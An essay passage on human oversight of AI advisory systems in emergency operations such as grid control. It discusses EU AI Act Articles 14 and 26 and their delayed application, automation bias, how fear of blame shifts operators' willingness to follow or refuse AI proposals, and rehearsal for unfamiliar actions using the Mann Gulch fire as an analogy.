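The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which few emergencies would leave time for.

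Most of these powers protect against operators wrongly following a recommendation. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, and an operator who refused every recommendation would not violate it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain risks, including to health or safety, they must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities. A grid operator that suspended its AI adviser during a storm would need crews who could manage without it.

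None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, follows on 2 August 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls the delay the regulation's most consequential change in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

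When the European Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take into account the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

Some AI systems that advise operators in emergencies may fall outside the high-risk category. Under the regulation's preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to assist users or optimise performance don't count. A supplier might describe a tool for relieving overloaded lines as optimisation, even though operators would rely on it in an emergency.

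Critics doubt that the oversight rules will work well even where they apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. It also examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty concerning people's awareness. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* notes that people trust accurate systems more, which makes them less likely to notice when one fails.

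### Who is answerable for following or refusing?

City staff involved in Lim's pilot asked who would be responsible if an AI recommendation was wrong. Lim's system logged every recommendation with the time, the model version and the data sources, and Lim reports that this increased the staff's trust. A log can show which record led to a wrong recommendation, but people still have to decide who is responsible for it.

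They should decide this before an emergency, because operators who expect blame may choose differently. The control room's threshold was 85 percent when every home counted equally. If an operator expects an inquiry to treat the harm from following a bad proposal as twice as serious, their own threshold rises to 92 percent, and they would refuse a proposal with a 90 percent chance of being right.

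Blame can also make operators too compliant. If managers questioned everyone who overruled the AI system, a wrongful refusal might feel five times as serious as its harm warranted. The threshold would then fall to 53 percent, and operators would follow many proposals that they should refuse.

Organisations can reduce both effects by judging operators on what they could have known and whether they applied the agreed rules. Klein lists a type of performance review that assesses the quality of decisions rather than the person who made them. If the shift saw current on the northern meter and opened the line, it shouldn't be blamed for a faulty sensor. The people who maintain the meter and the database would bear more responsibility. But an operator would be responsible for ignoring a reading of zero, or for refusing a proposal without a reason when it met every condition on the approved list.

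Managers should also rerun refused proposals in a simulator, since wrongful refusals are otherwise hard to detect. If they use the results for training rather than discipline, operators will have less reason to fear that refusing will count against them.

### What about an action nobody has rehearsed?

An obvious objection is that an action is no longer unfamiliar once a crew has practised it, so rehearsal can never cover an action that nobody thought of. A crew that has worked through fifty strange proposals might be as confused by the next one as Dodge's men were on the slope.

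However, crews can practise skills that apply to many proposals. They can learn to ask what an action depends on, find the instrument that shows whether that condition holds, and notice when the familiar option is failing. For example, a shift that had never disconnected a working power line could still ask where the power would go if they did.

General knowledge can also help with actions that nobody has drilled, as Dodge's knowledge of burned ground helped him. Grid operators who know how power divides among routes can see how removing one line might reduce the load on another.

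Trainers could test whether these skills carry over by keeping some unfamiliar proposals out of practice, then trying them on trained and untrained crews. If the trained crews did better only on proposals they had practised, they would merely have memorised the answers.

Some proposals will still depend on a fact that no instrument shows and nobody has time to check. Operators can prepare for these cases by learning beforehand when their familiar option stops working. For the men at Mann Gulch, that would have meant knowing how far away the ridge was.
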